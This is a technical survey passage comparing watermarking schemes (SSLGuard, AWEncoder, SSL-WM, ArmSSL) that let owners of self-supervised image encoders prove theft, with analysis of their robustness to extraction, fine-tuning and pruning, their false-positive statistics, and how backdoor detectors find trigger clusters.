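| Extracted with other STL-10 images, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
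| Extracted from an encoder watermarked without a shadow encoder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is the best evidence for the design. Without the rehearsal, the watermark vanished from all three copies, as it does from copied classifiers, although the BYOL copy was still good, with 94.5% accuracy on STL-10. All nine copies kept the watermark when the rehearsal was included.

These nine attacks closely resembled the simulated theft used to train the shadow encoder, though. They all used STL-10 photographs and the same loss, and six of them sent the same images the shadow encoder had trained on. Cong and colleagues chose these attacks because they had worked best on unmarked encoders, but the best images to send depend on what the thief wants the copy to do. In their experiments, a copy of the BYOL encoder made with CIFAR10 images reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR10, against 76.9% for one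 made with STL-10 images. A thief who wanted a CIFAR10 classifier would send CIFAR10 images, and these tests don't show whether the watermark would survive that.

Pruning mostly left the rate at 1.00. The rate fell furthest, to 0.50, for a BYOL encoder with 40% of its weights removed. Cong and colleagues think this suggests their threshold of 0.5 is reasonable, but their rule requires a rate *above* 0.5, so it would not flag this encoder as stolen. They also note that the owner could lower the threshold, since clean encoders scored zero.

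The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Cong and colleagues trained the pruned encoders to match the outputs of the watermarked victim. One BYOL encoder with 30% of its weights removed recovered from 91.7% to 95.4% accuracy on STL-10. The watermark rates rose as well, as one would expect when the encoders were learning from the watermarked encoder again. A thief would more naturally fine-tune on his own data for his own task, as in the attack that erased the rotation watermark, but Cong and colleagues didn't test this.

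The SSLGuard paper tests several ways of disturbing the input and output. Adding noise to the images left the watermark rate at 1.00, and adding noise to the vectors kept it above 0.50. Truncating every number in the vectors to an integer removed the watermark from the MoCo v2 encoder, but accuracy on STL-10 fell to 10%, no better than random guessing among its ten classes.

These tests don't include shuffling the vector's coordinates, although SSLGuard's decoder and the rotation predictor both depend on the coordinates being in the victim's order. The owner might be able to undo a simple shuffle by sending ordinary images to both encoders and matching coordinates that rise and fall together. If reordering made the two encoders' vectors match, that would be good evidence of copying even without the watermark.

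A thief can also add a second SSLGuard watermark. The original still scored 1.00 afterward and the new one at least 0.98, so both parties could present a working key. Poursiami and colleagues suggest that an owner publish a timestamped cryptographic hash of the key before releasing a model. The hash shows who had a key first without revealing it.

SSLGuard's design has two other limits. It needs the suspect encoder's vectors, so it can't test a service that returns only a classifier's predictions. The triggered images also produce such similar vectors that Jiang and colleagues detected the watermark in all 64 encoders they tried.

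### The odds of a chance match

Cong and colleagues justify the cosine rule by noting that two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. They take this from *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013), which gives the exact distribution of the angle.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Fix the secret vector and let the decoded vector be a random one of length one in 256 dimensions. Turning the axes doesn't change the problem, so let the secret vector lie along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its 256 coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/256. The average cosine is zero, and its standard deviation is

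$$\sqrt{1/256} = 1/16 = 0.0625$$

A cosine of 0.5 is therefore eight standard deviations from the average. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding that is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The exact distribution of Cai and colleagues has thinner tails. A cosine above 0.5 means an angle below 60 degrees, so

$$P(\cos\theta > 0.5) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(128)}{\Gamma(127.5)}\int_0^{\pi/3} (\sin\theta)^{254}\, d\theta \approx 6\times 10^{-18}$$

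where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Either way, the chance that one random vector matches is below 10⁻¹⁵.

SSLGuard requires more than 50 of 100 images to match. The same pattern covers a third of each image, so an encoder may return similar vectors for all of them, and they would then pass or fail together. The requirement may therefore reduce the chance of a false accusation less than it would if the 100 results were independent.

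The decoder is the more serious problem, because the calculation assumes that the decoded vector is independent of the secret one. The classifier test of Poursiami and colleagues meets the corresponding condition, because they draw each trigger's label at random, independently of the suspect model. An innocent classifier with ten classes therefore matches a given label with probability 1/10, however strange its answers are. They checked this with 36,000 trials per dataset, and on MNIST the false positive rate was 0.925%, against a calculated 0.935%.

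In SSLGuard, the owner trains the decoder to produce the secret vector, so the decoder's output is not random with respect to that vector, even when its input comes from an innocent encoder. In the extreme case, a decoder that ignored its input and always returned the secret vector would flag every encoder as stolen.

A milder bias could do the same. Suppose that for unfamiliar inputs the decoder returns a random vector of length 1 plus a fixed vector of length 0.7 in the secret direction. The typical cosine is then

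$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{1+0.7^2}} \approx 0.57$$

and nearly every image matches. SSLGuard's losses discourage such a bias for the clean, watermarked and shadow encoders. They place no direct limit on what the decoder does with vectors from any other encoder, and those are the vectors that matter for false accusations.

The experiments give little evidence that the test clears encoders that weren't used to train the decoders. The owner had trained the decoders on the same three clean encoders that scored 0.00, with a loss that pushed their scores on these same images towards zero, so the scores show only that the training worked.

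The better evidence comes from mismatched keys. Cong and colleagues tried each of the three keys on the two encoders that carried a different watermark, and all six rates were 0.00. Those encoders had not been used to train the decoder being tested. They were also a hard test for false positives, since they shared the victim's architecture and training images. But the six tests involved only three encoders, and even if the tests were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

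The true rate may well be very low. Measuring it would be quick, because testing an encoder takes two seconds once the key exists. An owner could run a key against every public encoder that returns vectors of the right length and report how many the test flags.

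## Wu et al., AWEncoder and SSL-WM: watermarks read through a downstream classifier

SSLGuard and the rotation test both need the suspect encoder's vectors, so neither works against a thief who sells only a classifier's predictions. To catch that thief, the owner needs a watermark that can be detected from the classifier's predicted labels, whatever task the thief chooses.

Three watermarks deal with this by controlling where the encoder places marked images in representation space, which affects the labels that any classifier built on the encoder assigns to them. Wu and colleagues published the first in January 2022. *AWEncoder* followed that August, and Lv and colleagues presented SSL-WM at the security conference NDSS in 2024.

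| Watermark | What a stolen encoder does with marked images | What the verifier looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Moves them away from their normal place | Labels that turn wrong |
| AWEncoder | Leaves them in place, though the mark would displace them in the original encoder | Labels that stay the same |
| SSL-WM | Gathers them all in one place | One label for most images |

All three can work with predicted labels alone. AWEncoder also has a test for verifiers who can see the vectors.

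### Labels that turn wrong

Wu and colleagues add a fixed trigger to images and train the encoder to map these images to vectors far from those the clean encoder produces. A downstream classifier is trained only on ordinary images, so it usually assigns the wrong class to a displaced vector. When Lv and colleagues tested the method, downstream classifiers mislabeled 89.01% of triggered images on average.

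The verifier can notice a wrong label only if the classifier normally labels the image correctly. Jiang and colleagues argue that this makes the check unreliable when the downstream images differ from those the owner uses. If the owner sends pictures of animals to a traffic-sign classifier, no label is correct. The classifier may put nearly all the animals into one or two classes, with or without the trigger, so the owner sees no change.

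Even with traffic signs as test images, the classifier may be too inaccurate for the check to work. In one of Lv and colleagues' experiments, a classifier built on an unmarked CLIP encoder recognised only 29.83% of traffic signs. Because it got about 70% of them wrong without any trigger, a count of wrong labels would be weak evidence of theft.

The watermark is also easy to forge. Lv and colleagues used optimisation to compute a patch that disrupts the watermarked encoder. Downstream classifiers mislabelled 92.32% of the images carrying this patch, slightly more than with the real trigger. Lv and colleagues suggest computing the trigger from the owner's name and a secret key with a hash function. The hash is practically impossible to reverse, so a forger who starts with a working patch can't find a name and key that produce it.

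### Labels that stay the same

AWEncoder uses an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern computed from a network's own weights to make it misread images. The journal version, *AWEncoder* (2023), describes three steps:

1. The owner picks a key image k, a picture of a plane in the main experiments, and computes a single pattern w that moves the vector of any image towards the vector of k. The encoder E doesn't change during this step:

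$$\min_{w}\ \underset{x}{\mathrm{average}}\ \Big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(E(x+w),\,E(k)\big)\Big]$$

2. The owner trains the encoder further with its usual contrastive loss and a second loss, weighted 40 times, that penalises any difference between its outputs for an image with and without w. The encoder learns to ignore the pattern.
3. The verifier collects 1,000 images related to the suspect's task, adds w to each, and counts how many keep their label. A high share indicates theft. With representation access, the verifier compares the vectors instead.

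The sign of theft is thus that a pattern made to fool the original encoder no longer works. The journal version states the rule inconsistently. It requires the score to be below the threshold but also to be as high as possible. The below-threshold requirement is probably left over from the 2022 version, in which a low score meant that the watermark was present.

The experiments used SimCLR and MoCo v2 encoders, trained on CIFAR10 or on 30 categories of ImageNet, with classifiers for STL-10, traffic signs and ten other ImageNet categories. The watermark slightly lowered accuracy on these tasks. When the verifier saw only labels, fine-tuning and pruning weakened the watermark, but they weakened that of Wu and colleagues more. When the verifier could see the vectors, pruning had little effect, and *AWEncoder* reports that the owner could still recognise a fine-tuned encoder "by applying a suitable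 threshold". In a real dispute, the owner would have to fix that threshold in advance.

The evidence that the test clears innocent encoders is weak. The clean encoder in the comparison was the owner's own, before watermarking, and the owner had computed w to fool it, so its labels were bound to change. A rival's encoder might not react to w, because adversarial patterns don't always transfer between networks, and its unchanged labels would then look like theft. An encoder trained to resist such patterns would be at particular risk.

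A pattern computed from a different encoder, a ResNet-50, scored much lower on the watermarked ResNet-18 than the correct pattern did, which is mildly reassuring. Some patterns evidently do carry over between networks. But this experiment doesn't test the correct pattern on independent encoders.

A change of domain could also cause false accusations here, whereas in Wu et al.'s test it tends to hide a theft. A traffic-sign classifier that puts all animals into one class will keep doing so when the owner adds w, whichever encoder it uses. Using images that suit the classifier's task reduces this risk.

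### One place for every triggered image

SSL-WM doesn't require any particular label to change or stay the same. The owner adds a small trigger t to many images and trains the encoder to return nearly the same vector for all of them:

$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \lambda L_{\text{wm}}, \qquad L_{\text{wm}} = -\sum_{i\neq j} \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x_i\oplus t),\,E(x_j\oplus t)\big)$$

Here xᵢ ⊕ t is image i with the trigger pasted on, and λ sets the weight of the watermark loss. The utility loss is the encoder's ordinary training loss, such as the contrastive loss in SimCLR. It separates ordinary images by content, while the watermark loss pulls triggered images together. Neither loss specifies where the triggered images should gather, so training can place them wherever they interfere least with how the encoder handles ordinary images.

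A downstream classifier turns each vector into a label by a fixed rule. If a hundred triggered images have nearly the same vector, nearly all of them get the same label, even if the owner didn't anticipate the classes when training the encoder. The owner can't predict which label it will be, but doesn't need to. The main exception is when the vectors lie on the border between two classes, where small differences between them could lead to different labels.

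This works only if the trigger has the same effect on images from the thief's task as on the owner's training images. Lv and colleagues therefore trained the watermark on 8,000 images from CIFAR10, ImageNet, STL-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They relied on earlier work suggesting that features that stay the same across several kinds of data tend to carry over to new kinds. When one of these datasets was also used for the thief's task, they left it out.

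### Turning labels into a verdict

The simplest test would be to measure the share of triggered images in the most common class. Lv and colleagues rejected this because a suitable threshold would depend on the number of classes. They use the entropy of the labels instead:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

where M is the number of classes and yᵢ the share of images that the classifier puts into class i. Entropy is zero if all images get the same label and highest if the labels are spread evenly. (The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the test needs it.)

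The verifier takes several sets of ordinary images from the suspect's task, with equal numbers from every class (30 in the experiments), and makes a triggered set in the same way. The owner must therefore know the task by the time of the test, and must have suitable images for it. For each set, the verifier computes the entropy of the classifier's labels. The outlier index then measures how far the triggered set's entropy lies below the others:

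$$\text{index} = \frac{\mathrm{median}(H_{\text{all}}) - H_{\text{triggered}}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

H_all contains the entropies of all the sets, including the triggered one. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of these values from their median. It measures spread, as the standard deviation does, but a single extreme value barely changes it. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for a normal distribution. If the index exceeds 3, the verifier declares the encoder stolen.

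### An invented example with 100 images

Suppose the suspect sells a ten-class classifier. The verifier sends it six sets of 100 ordinary images, with ten images from each class. A perfect classifier would assign ten images to each class, so its predicted labels would have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32. The suspect's classifier makes some mistakes, and the six entropies are 3.26, 3.27, 3.28, 3.29, 3.30 and 3.31.

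The table shows three possible results for the 100 triggered images:

| Labels of the triggered images | Entropy | Outlier index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in one class, 1 in each of the other nine | 0.72 | 86 | Stolen |
| 12 in one class, 8 in another, 10 in each of the other eight | 3.32 | −1.0 | Not flagged |
| 28 in one class, 8 in each of the other nine | 3.14 | 4.7 | Stolen |

In the top row, the median of all seven entropies is 3.28 and their MAD is 0.02, so the index is 2.56/(1.4826 × 0.02), or about 86.

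The bottom row could come from an innocent encoder. Suppose the trigger is a blue patch that makes an ordinary classifier mistake 18 more pictures for ships. The effect is weak, since the classifier still puts 72 of the 100 images in other classes. But the ordinary sets differ so little from one another that even a small drop in entropy gives an index above 3.

### Results on watermarked and clean encoders

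Lv and colleagues tested five image encoders and BERT, a language model. They trained SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and BiGAN, which learns by generating images rather than by contrast, on CIFAR10, and added the watermark to the released versions of CLIP and BERT. The thief's image classifiers sorted images from CIFAR10, STL-10, a traffic sign dataset and CINIC-10, except that CLIP was not tested on CINIC-10. In the main image experiments, the thief froze the encoder and trained only the classifier, but with BERT the thief trained the whole network.

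| Encoder | Index with watermark | Index without watermark | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 22.24 to 99.45 | −1.74 to 0.02 | −0.5 |
| MoCo v2 | 27.26 to 99.45 | −3.92 to −0.31 | −1.3 |
| BYOL | 3.67 to 32.54 | −1.09 to −0.57 | +4.2 |
| CLIP | 4.22 to 57.07 | −3.59 to 0.14 | −1.0 |
| BiGAN | 3.74 to 27.09 | −1.62 to 0.67 | −3.5 |
| BERT | 16.18 to 63.42 | −0.09 to 1.22 | −0.7 |

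The test detected the watermark in all 22 combinations of encoder and task and flagged none of the clean ones. Traffic-sign classification is the best check of an unforeseen task, because the other three image tasks share the same ten classes. The index for traffic signs ranged from 5.94 to 53.97.

Lv and colleagues also applied their test to encoders carrying SSLGuard's watermark and detected the mark in only one of four tasks. However, the trigger covered just 1.56% of each image, whereas SSLGuard's designers used 35%.

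They report an average loss of accuracy of only 0.41 percentage points. The average is this low largely because BYOL became more accurate with the watermark, perhaps because the added noise helped its training. Without BYOL, the average loss is about 1.4 points. They also report an average increase in training time of 22.81%, but the increase was much larger for SimCLR, which took 1,072 minutes with the watermark and 603 without it, and for BYOL, whose training time almost exactly doubled. The average is low because BiGAN took 6,700 minutes to train anyway, so the watermark hardly affected its total.

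### How safe innocent encoders are

The four clean CIFAR10 encoders were trained on the same data and with the same algorithms as their watermarked counterparts, which makes them a fairly hard test for false positives. But the 22 results come from attaching different classifiers to only six clean encoders.

Lv and colleagues take an index above 3 to mean a probability of at least 99.7% that the encoder carries the watermark, because 99.7% of values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean. That figure describes how sets of ordinary images vary on one classifier. A pasted pattern can shift an innocent classifier's labels too, so the figure doesn't give the share of innocent encoders that would stay below 3.

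Their own results show that it can, since two of the 22 clean results, −3.92 and −3.59, are more than three units from zero. If the 99.7% figure applied to innocent encoders, a value that far from zero would occur about once in 300 tests. Both are on the harmless side, where the trigger made the labels more varied, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

Jiang and colleagues later repeated the SSL-WM experiment. In every task, classifiers built on watermarked encoders put more than 85% of triggered images into one class, and the index ranged from 17.56 to 31.43. For clean encoders the index ranged from 1.72 to 4.53, so at least one clean encoder exceeded the threshold of 3. Jiang and colleagues don't comment on this and may have computed the index slightly differently.

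Raising the threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the highest clean value in the retest, 4.53, is above three of the values that Lv and colleagues measured for watermarked encoders. The share of the most common class separated the two groups much better in the retest. It was over 85% for watermarked encoders and 10% to 15% for clean ones. A verifier could therefore require a large share as well as a high index, and adjust the required share for the number of classes.

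### Fine-tuning

A thief who wants a good classifier may train the whole network on his own data, including the encoder. Lv and colleagues did this with two watermarked encoders:

| Encoder and task | Frozen encoder: accuracy | Index | Whole network trained: accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR10 | 83.81% | 99.45 | 85.19% | 34.05 |
| SimCLR, STL-10 | 71.29% | 22.24 | 76.00% | 44.76 |
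| SimCLR, traffic signs | 64.29% | 53.43 | 97.99% | 480.54 |
| SimCLR, CINIC-10 | 70.34% | 37.47 | 75.09% | 45.85 |
| CLIP, CIFAR10 | 70.20% | 4.22 | 86.00% | 31.86 |
| CLIP, STL-10 | 92.60% | 57.07 | 81.79% | 21.51 |
| CLIP, traffic signs | 26.50% | 5.94 | 93.13% | 100.71 |

The test still detected the watermark in all seven cases, and the index rose in five. Fine-tuning didn't necessarily strengthen the watermark, because the index can rise even if the triggered images behave as before, when the MAD in its divisor shrinks. A classifier that is right 98% of the time returns almost the same spread of labels for every balanced set of ordinary images, which makes the MAD tiny. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, entropy can't exceed log₂ 43, or 5.43, so an index of 480.54 is possible only if the MAD was below 0.008.

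Lv and colleagues also trained the finished classifiers further on 30% of the test images, and the index stayed well above 3. They used low learning rates, so the weights may not have changed much.

Fine-tuning on clean images may leave a watermark in place because no part of the loss penalises the model's response to the secret trigger. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined this for classifiers with backdoors, which respond to a trigger much as watermarked models do. For three of the four backdoors, the response was still strong after fine-tuning. The exception was BadNets, which uses a simple fixed pattern such as a white square. SSL-WM's trigger is also a fixed pattern, so this argument alone doesn't explain why its watermark survived.

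SSL-WM's test also tolerates fine-tuning that moves the whole cluster of triggered images, even into another class. The labels will still be concentrated as long as the cluster stays together. SSLGuard, by contrast, needs the decoded vectors to keep pointing in a fixed direction.

Wei and colleagues also found that moving the weights further in the direction of fine-tuning weakened the response to the trigger, with little loss of performance on clean images. A watermark that survives ordinary fine-tuning could therefore still fail against a thief who tries to remove it. Jiang and colleagues found that the tight cluster also makes SSL-WM's watermark easier for such a thief to detect.

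### Pruning and added noise

Lv and colleagues pruned 10% to 90% of the weights in the SimCLR classifiers. Removing less than 30% hardly affected accuracy, and the index stayed far above 3. Removing 90% brought the index below 3, but average accuracy fell to 17.5%, too low for the stolen model to be worth selling. Lv and colleagues suspect that triggered and ordinary images activate many of the same neurons, so pruning can't remove the watermark without also harming the encoder's normal performance.

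Adding noise to the images didn't hide the watermark either. When the noise lowered accuracy by at most three points, the index was between 22.97 and 167.50. Adding noise to the classifier's output ruined the classifier's accuracy before hiding the watermark.

### Copies made by query

None of this evidence concerns extraction, which Lv and colleagues left for future work, noting that nobody knew whether a thief could copy an encoder effectively when its owner offers only a downstream classifier. But a thief can also copy an encoder whose owner sells vectors, then build a classifier on the copy and sell only predictions.

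SSL-WM would probably fail to identify that copy. SSLGuard's watermark passed to copies only when its training included a simulated theft, and SSL-WM's training doesn't include one. The *AWEncoder* experiments don't cover extraction either.

*MEA-Defender* (2024), a later watermark, is designed to carry over into extracted copies. Its tests include copies of self-supervised encoders trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and on CIFAR10. In the tests with ordinary classifiers, the watermark carried over more strongly with some extraction attacks than others. According to the paper, this is because those attacks reproduce the victim's decision boundaries more faithfully, and the watermark along with them.

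## ArmSSL: a watermark built to escape detection (2026)

A thief who suspects that an encoder is watermarked can look for the watermark before selling the encoder. SSLGuard and SSL-WM make this fairly easy, because both train the encoder to return nearly the same vector for every image with the trigger. Jiang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between those vectors, compared with 0.85 between the vectors of ordinary images from a single class. When they plotted the vectors, the triggered images formed a tight group separate from the ordinary images. In a clean encoder, the two groups overlapped.

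Their own watermark, ArmSSL, avoids this isolated cluster. It also works with either representation or prediction access.

### How detectors find the cluster

Attackers plant backdoors in a model to make it misbehave. Detectors built to find these backdoors can also find watermarks that rely on a trigger.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, which examines an encoder directly. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes unrelated images produce nearly the same vector. A clean encoder needs a large pattern, while an encoder with an isolated cluster needs only a small one. DECREE flags the encoder if the pattern is smaller than a tenth of the maximum size. In one example, the trigger raised the average similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. In the main experiments,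 DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) examines a trained classifier instead. For each class, it searches for the input on which the classifier scores that class above the others by the widest margin. A backdoor that sends triggered images to one class tends to give that class an unusually wide margin, so MM-BD checks whether any class's margin stands out.

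Jiang and colleagues ran DECREE on 64 encoders with SSLGuard's watermark and 64 with SSL-WM's. DECREE flagged all of them, and wrongly flagged one of 64 clean encoders in each comparison. The triggers it reconstructed looked much like the real ones. In each of four tasks, MM-BD flagged all 64 classifiers built on SSL-WM encoders and none of the clean ones.

Lv and colleagues had seen the separate cluster in their own plots, but they still considered SSL-WM stealthy because six other detection methods had missed the watermark. Beatrix recognised at most 0.4% of the triggered images, and the patterns Neural Cleanse reconstructed did not overlap with the real trigger. But Neural Cleanse looks for a suspicious class in a classifier, and Feng and colleagues show why that can fail for encoders. Neural Cleanse detected their backdoored encoder through a classifier for house numbers, the task the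 attacker had targeted, but not through classifiers for two other tasks.

Finding a watermark doesn't remove it, though a thief who has reconstructed the trigger could reject images that carry it or try to train the encoder to stop responding to it. Jiang and colleagues write that no earlier encoder watermark can survive detection or removal, but for SSLGuard and SSL-WM they demonstrate only detection. The rotation watermark doesn't form such a cluster, but it disappeared in their tests after fine-tuning or pruning.

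### How the owner embeds the watermark

SSL-WM's ownership test depends on the cluster, so an owner who removes the cluster needs another signal. ArmSSL uses the distance between an image's vector and the vector of the same image with the trigger added.

The owner fine-tunes W, a copy of a finished encoder C. A clustering algorithm first groups the unlabelled training images by their features. The owner picks one cluster at random as the source class, selects 200 representative images from it (500 for ImageNet), and pastes the trigger t onto a copy of each image x to produce x ⊕ t. The owner also takes representative images from the centres of other clusters and uses their vectors as anchors.

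The verification loss pushes the two vectors in each pair towards a right angle:

$$L_{\text{wm}} = \underset{x}{\mathrm{average}}\ \big|\mathrm{sim}\big(W(x),\,W(x\oplus t)\big)\big|$$

Normally, a small patch barely changes an image's vector, so the similarity is close to 1. ArmSSL trains the encoder to lower it to about 0 for these pairs.

This loss alone would allow all the triggered images to gather in one place. The owner therefore assigns them in groups to different anchors and pulls each towards its own anchor, aₓ:

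$$L_{\text{entgl}} = \underset{x}{\mathrm{average}}\ \Big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(W(x\oplus t),\,a_x\big)\Big]$$

If the source class consists mostly of planes, some triggered planes end up among the trucks and others among the horses.

A third loss makes the triggered images as a whole resemble the ordinary ones. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two clouds of points along many random directions. For each of J directions, the owner projects both clouds onto a line and sorts the resulting numbers. With n vectors in each cloud,

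$$L_{\text{dis}} = \left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_{j,i}-w_{j,i}\big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where c_{j,i} is the i-th smallest number for the ordinary images along direction j, and w_{j,i} is the i-th smallest for the triggered ones.

Suppose three ordinary images lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction and three triggered images all lie at 2. Both sets average 2, but their sorted positions differ by 1, 0 and 1, so the distance is √(2/3), or about 0.82. If the triggered images lie at 1.1, 2 and 2.9, the distance falls to about 0.08. The loss therefore penalises a tight cluster even in the middle of the ordinary images. Jiang and colleagues modelled the loss on DRUPE, a backdoor attack that also blends triggered images into the ordinary ones.

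The last loss keeps the encoder useful by holding its vectors for ordinary images close to those of the original:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = 1-\underset{x}{\mathrm{average}}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(W(x),\,C(x)\big)$$

Here the average runs over the whole training set. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{ref}} + \beta L_{\text{wm}} + \alpha\,(L_{\text{entgl}}+L_{\text{dis}})$$

where α and β set the balance between hiding the watermark and being able to verify it. Training begins with only the first two losses and adds the two hiding losses after a few epochs.

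SSL-WM preserves the encoder's accuracy by continuing to use its original training loss. Jiang and colleagues avoided this because it takes more computation and because alterations such as blurring can distort the trigger. Embedding ArmSSL took 4.07% to 7.66% of the total training time.

### The test with representation access

The owner sends both images of each pair to the suspect encoder S and computes

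$$M(x)=\big|\mathrm{sim}\big(S(x),\,S(x\oplus t)\big)\big|$$

An independent encoder should give values close to 1. A one-sided t-test checks whether the average of 1 − M exceeds a set margin, and the owner declares the encoder stolen if p is below 0.05.

Both vectors come from the suspect, so shuffling the coordinates doesn't help the thief here, although it would defeat the cosine score and probably the rotation test. The thief could push all the similarities towards 1 by adding a large constant to every coordinate, but the owner could undo this by subtracting the average of the suspect's vectors.

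### The test with prediction access

If the thief sells only a classifier's predictions, the owner compares the classifier's confidence in the two images of each pair. The null hypothesis is

$$P_{\text{ordinary}} \le P_{\text{triggered}}+\tau$$

where τ is the margin. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.15 for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette and to 0.2 for those trained on ImageNet. They are not quite clear about what P is. They describe the difference between two full lists of class probabilities, but the hypothesis compares single numbers. P is probably the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the ordinary image.

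That class doesn't have to be correct. A traffic-sign classifier may mistake a plane for a no-entry sign, and the test still works if the trigger makes the classifier much less confident. This is an advantage over Wu and colleagues' watermark.

The test includes a margin because a pasted patch can slightly disturb an innocent classifier too. Suppose the owner sends 200 pairs to such a classifier, and its confidence falls by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√200, or about 0.0071. Without a margin, t is 0.03/0.0071, or about 4.2, and p is about 0.00002, so the owner would wrongly declare the encoder stolen. With a margin of 0.15, t is (0.03 − 0.15)/0.0071, or about −17, and p is practically 1.

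Innocent encoders should therefore give p-values close to 1, instead of values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A p-value of 1.00 means that the average drop is clearly smaller than the margin, but the trigger may still have some effect. The test would still flag an innocent classifier whose average drop exceeded the margin.

The margin can also let a thief escape detection. Confidence can't fall by more than its starting value, so the test will miss a stolen classifier whose confidence on the owner's ordinary images is below 0.15, whatever the trigger does. Such low confidence is most likely when there are many classes, but the test worked on tasks with 100 and 200 classes. The test requires probabilities or a substitute for them, whereas SSL-WM can work with labels alone.

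### Fine-tuning and pruning

Jiang and colleagues tested 42 combinations of encoder and task, using SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. With prediction access, the highest p-value for a direct copy was 7.16 × 10⁻¹⁷. The clean encoders' p-values ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.98.

The next table shows six of the tasks for SimCLR encoders. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy before and after pruning.

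| Encoder trained on | Thief's task | Direct copy: p | Whole network fine-tuned: p | 85% pruned: p | Accuracy, unpruned and 85% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.43 × 10⁻²⁶ | 4.21 × 10⁻²³ | 3.46 × 10⁻¹² | 86.6%, 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 7.16 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.77 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.56 × 10⁻⁹ | 77.7%, 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 1.59 × 10⁻²³ | 5.21 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0098 | 76.4%, 65.6% |
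| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 3.12 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 5.36 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 9.43 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 71.2%, 65.0% |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 3.27 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.61 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹¹ | 94.6%, 82.4% |
| ImageNet | Traffic signs | 3.69 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6.21 × 10⁻⁹ | 77.3%, 68.3% |

The fine-tuning result is more impressive, because a thief would fine-tune the encoder anyway. Jiang and colleagues trained every layer for 30 to 100 epochs, at a learning rate ten to a hundred times higher than Lv and colleagues used to further train finished classifiers. With the ImageNet encoder, the thief's accuracy on traffic signs rose from 77% to 93%, and the owner could still detect the watermark.

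With prediction access, the test failed only when 99% of the weights were pruned, by which point accuracy had fallen to between 10% and 25%. With representation access, the test still worked at 60% pruning but failed at 85%, where the p-value was 1.00 for both encoders tested. Their accuracy had dropped to 41% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on Imagenette. Jiang and colleagues tested no level between 60% and 85%, so the watermark may have disappeared while the encoder was still useful. They also don't report what happens if the thief retrains the encoder after pruning, which could restore its accuracy without restoring the watermark.

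ArmSSL also worked on DINOv2, which uses a vision transformer rather than the ResNets in the other experiments. With prediction access, the p-value was 3.07 × 10⁻²⁵ for a direct copy and 9.59 × 10⁻¹⁸ after full fine-tuning.

Jiang and colleagues recommend using only 200 image pairs, which take about ten seconds to test. With 20 pairs, the p-values for four classifiers built on an Imagenette encoder ranged from 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.018, and two of the four would not have been flagged as stolen at a 1% threshold.

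The watermark reduced average accuracy by 1.13 percentage points for encoders trained on ImageNet and by 0.25 to 0.61 points for those trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the algorithm. The BYOL encoder trained on Imagenette lost more, about 2.4 points on average. But one SimCLR encoder became 12.6 points better at reading house numbers, which the paper doesn't explain.

### Sixty-four independent encoders

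For false positives, Jiang and colleagues built 64 SimCLR encoders without using the victim. They fall into four kinds:

| Training data | Training settings |
|---|---|
| Different from the victim's | Same |
| Same | Different |
| Same | Same |
| Different | Different |

The test flagged none of them. With prediction access, the average p-values for each kind and task lay between 0.98 and 1.00.

This is stronger evidence than exists for SSLGuard or SSL-WM, whose developers tested only three and six clean encoders, respectively. It also includes the innocent encoder that is hardest to clear, one trained on the victim's own images with the victim's own settings. Tests for whether an encoder was trained on the victim's data would flag this one if they work as intended. ArmSSL clears it because ordinary training doesn't teach an encoder to move an image's embedding far away when the owner's trigger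 is added.

However, all 64 encoders shared the victim's architecture and training algorithm. A rival's encoder might use another architecture and be more sensitive to small patches. Even 64 clean results don't rule out a small false-positive rate.

### Running the detectors on ArmSSL

Jiang and colleagues then repeated the detection experiments with their own watermark:

| Watermark | Encoders flagged by DECREE | Classifiers flagged by MM-BD, per task |
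|---|---|---|
| SSL-WM | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| SSLGuard | 64 of 64 | Not reported |
| ArmSSL | 8 of 64 | 0 to 4 of 64 |

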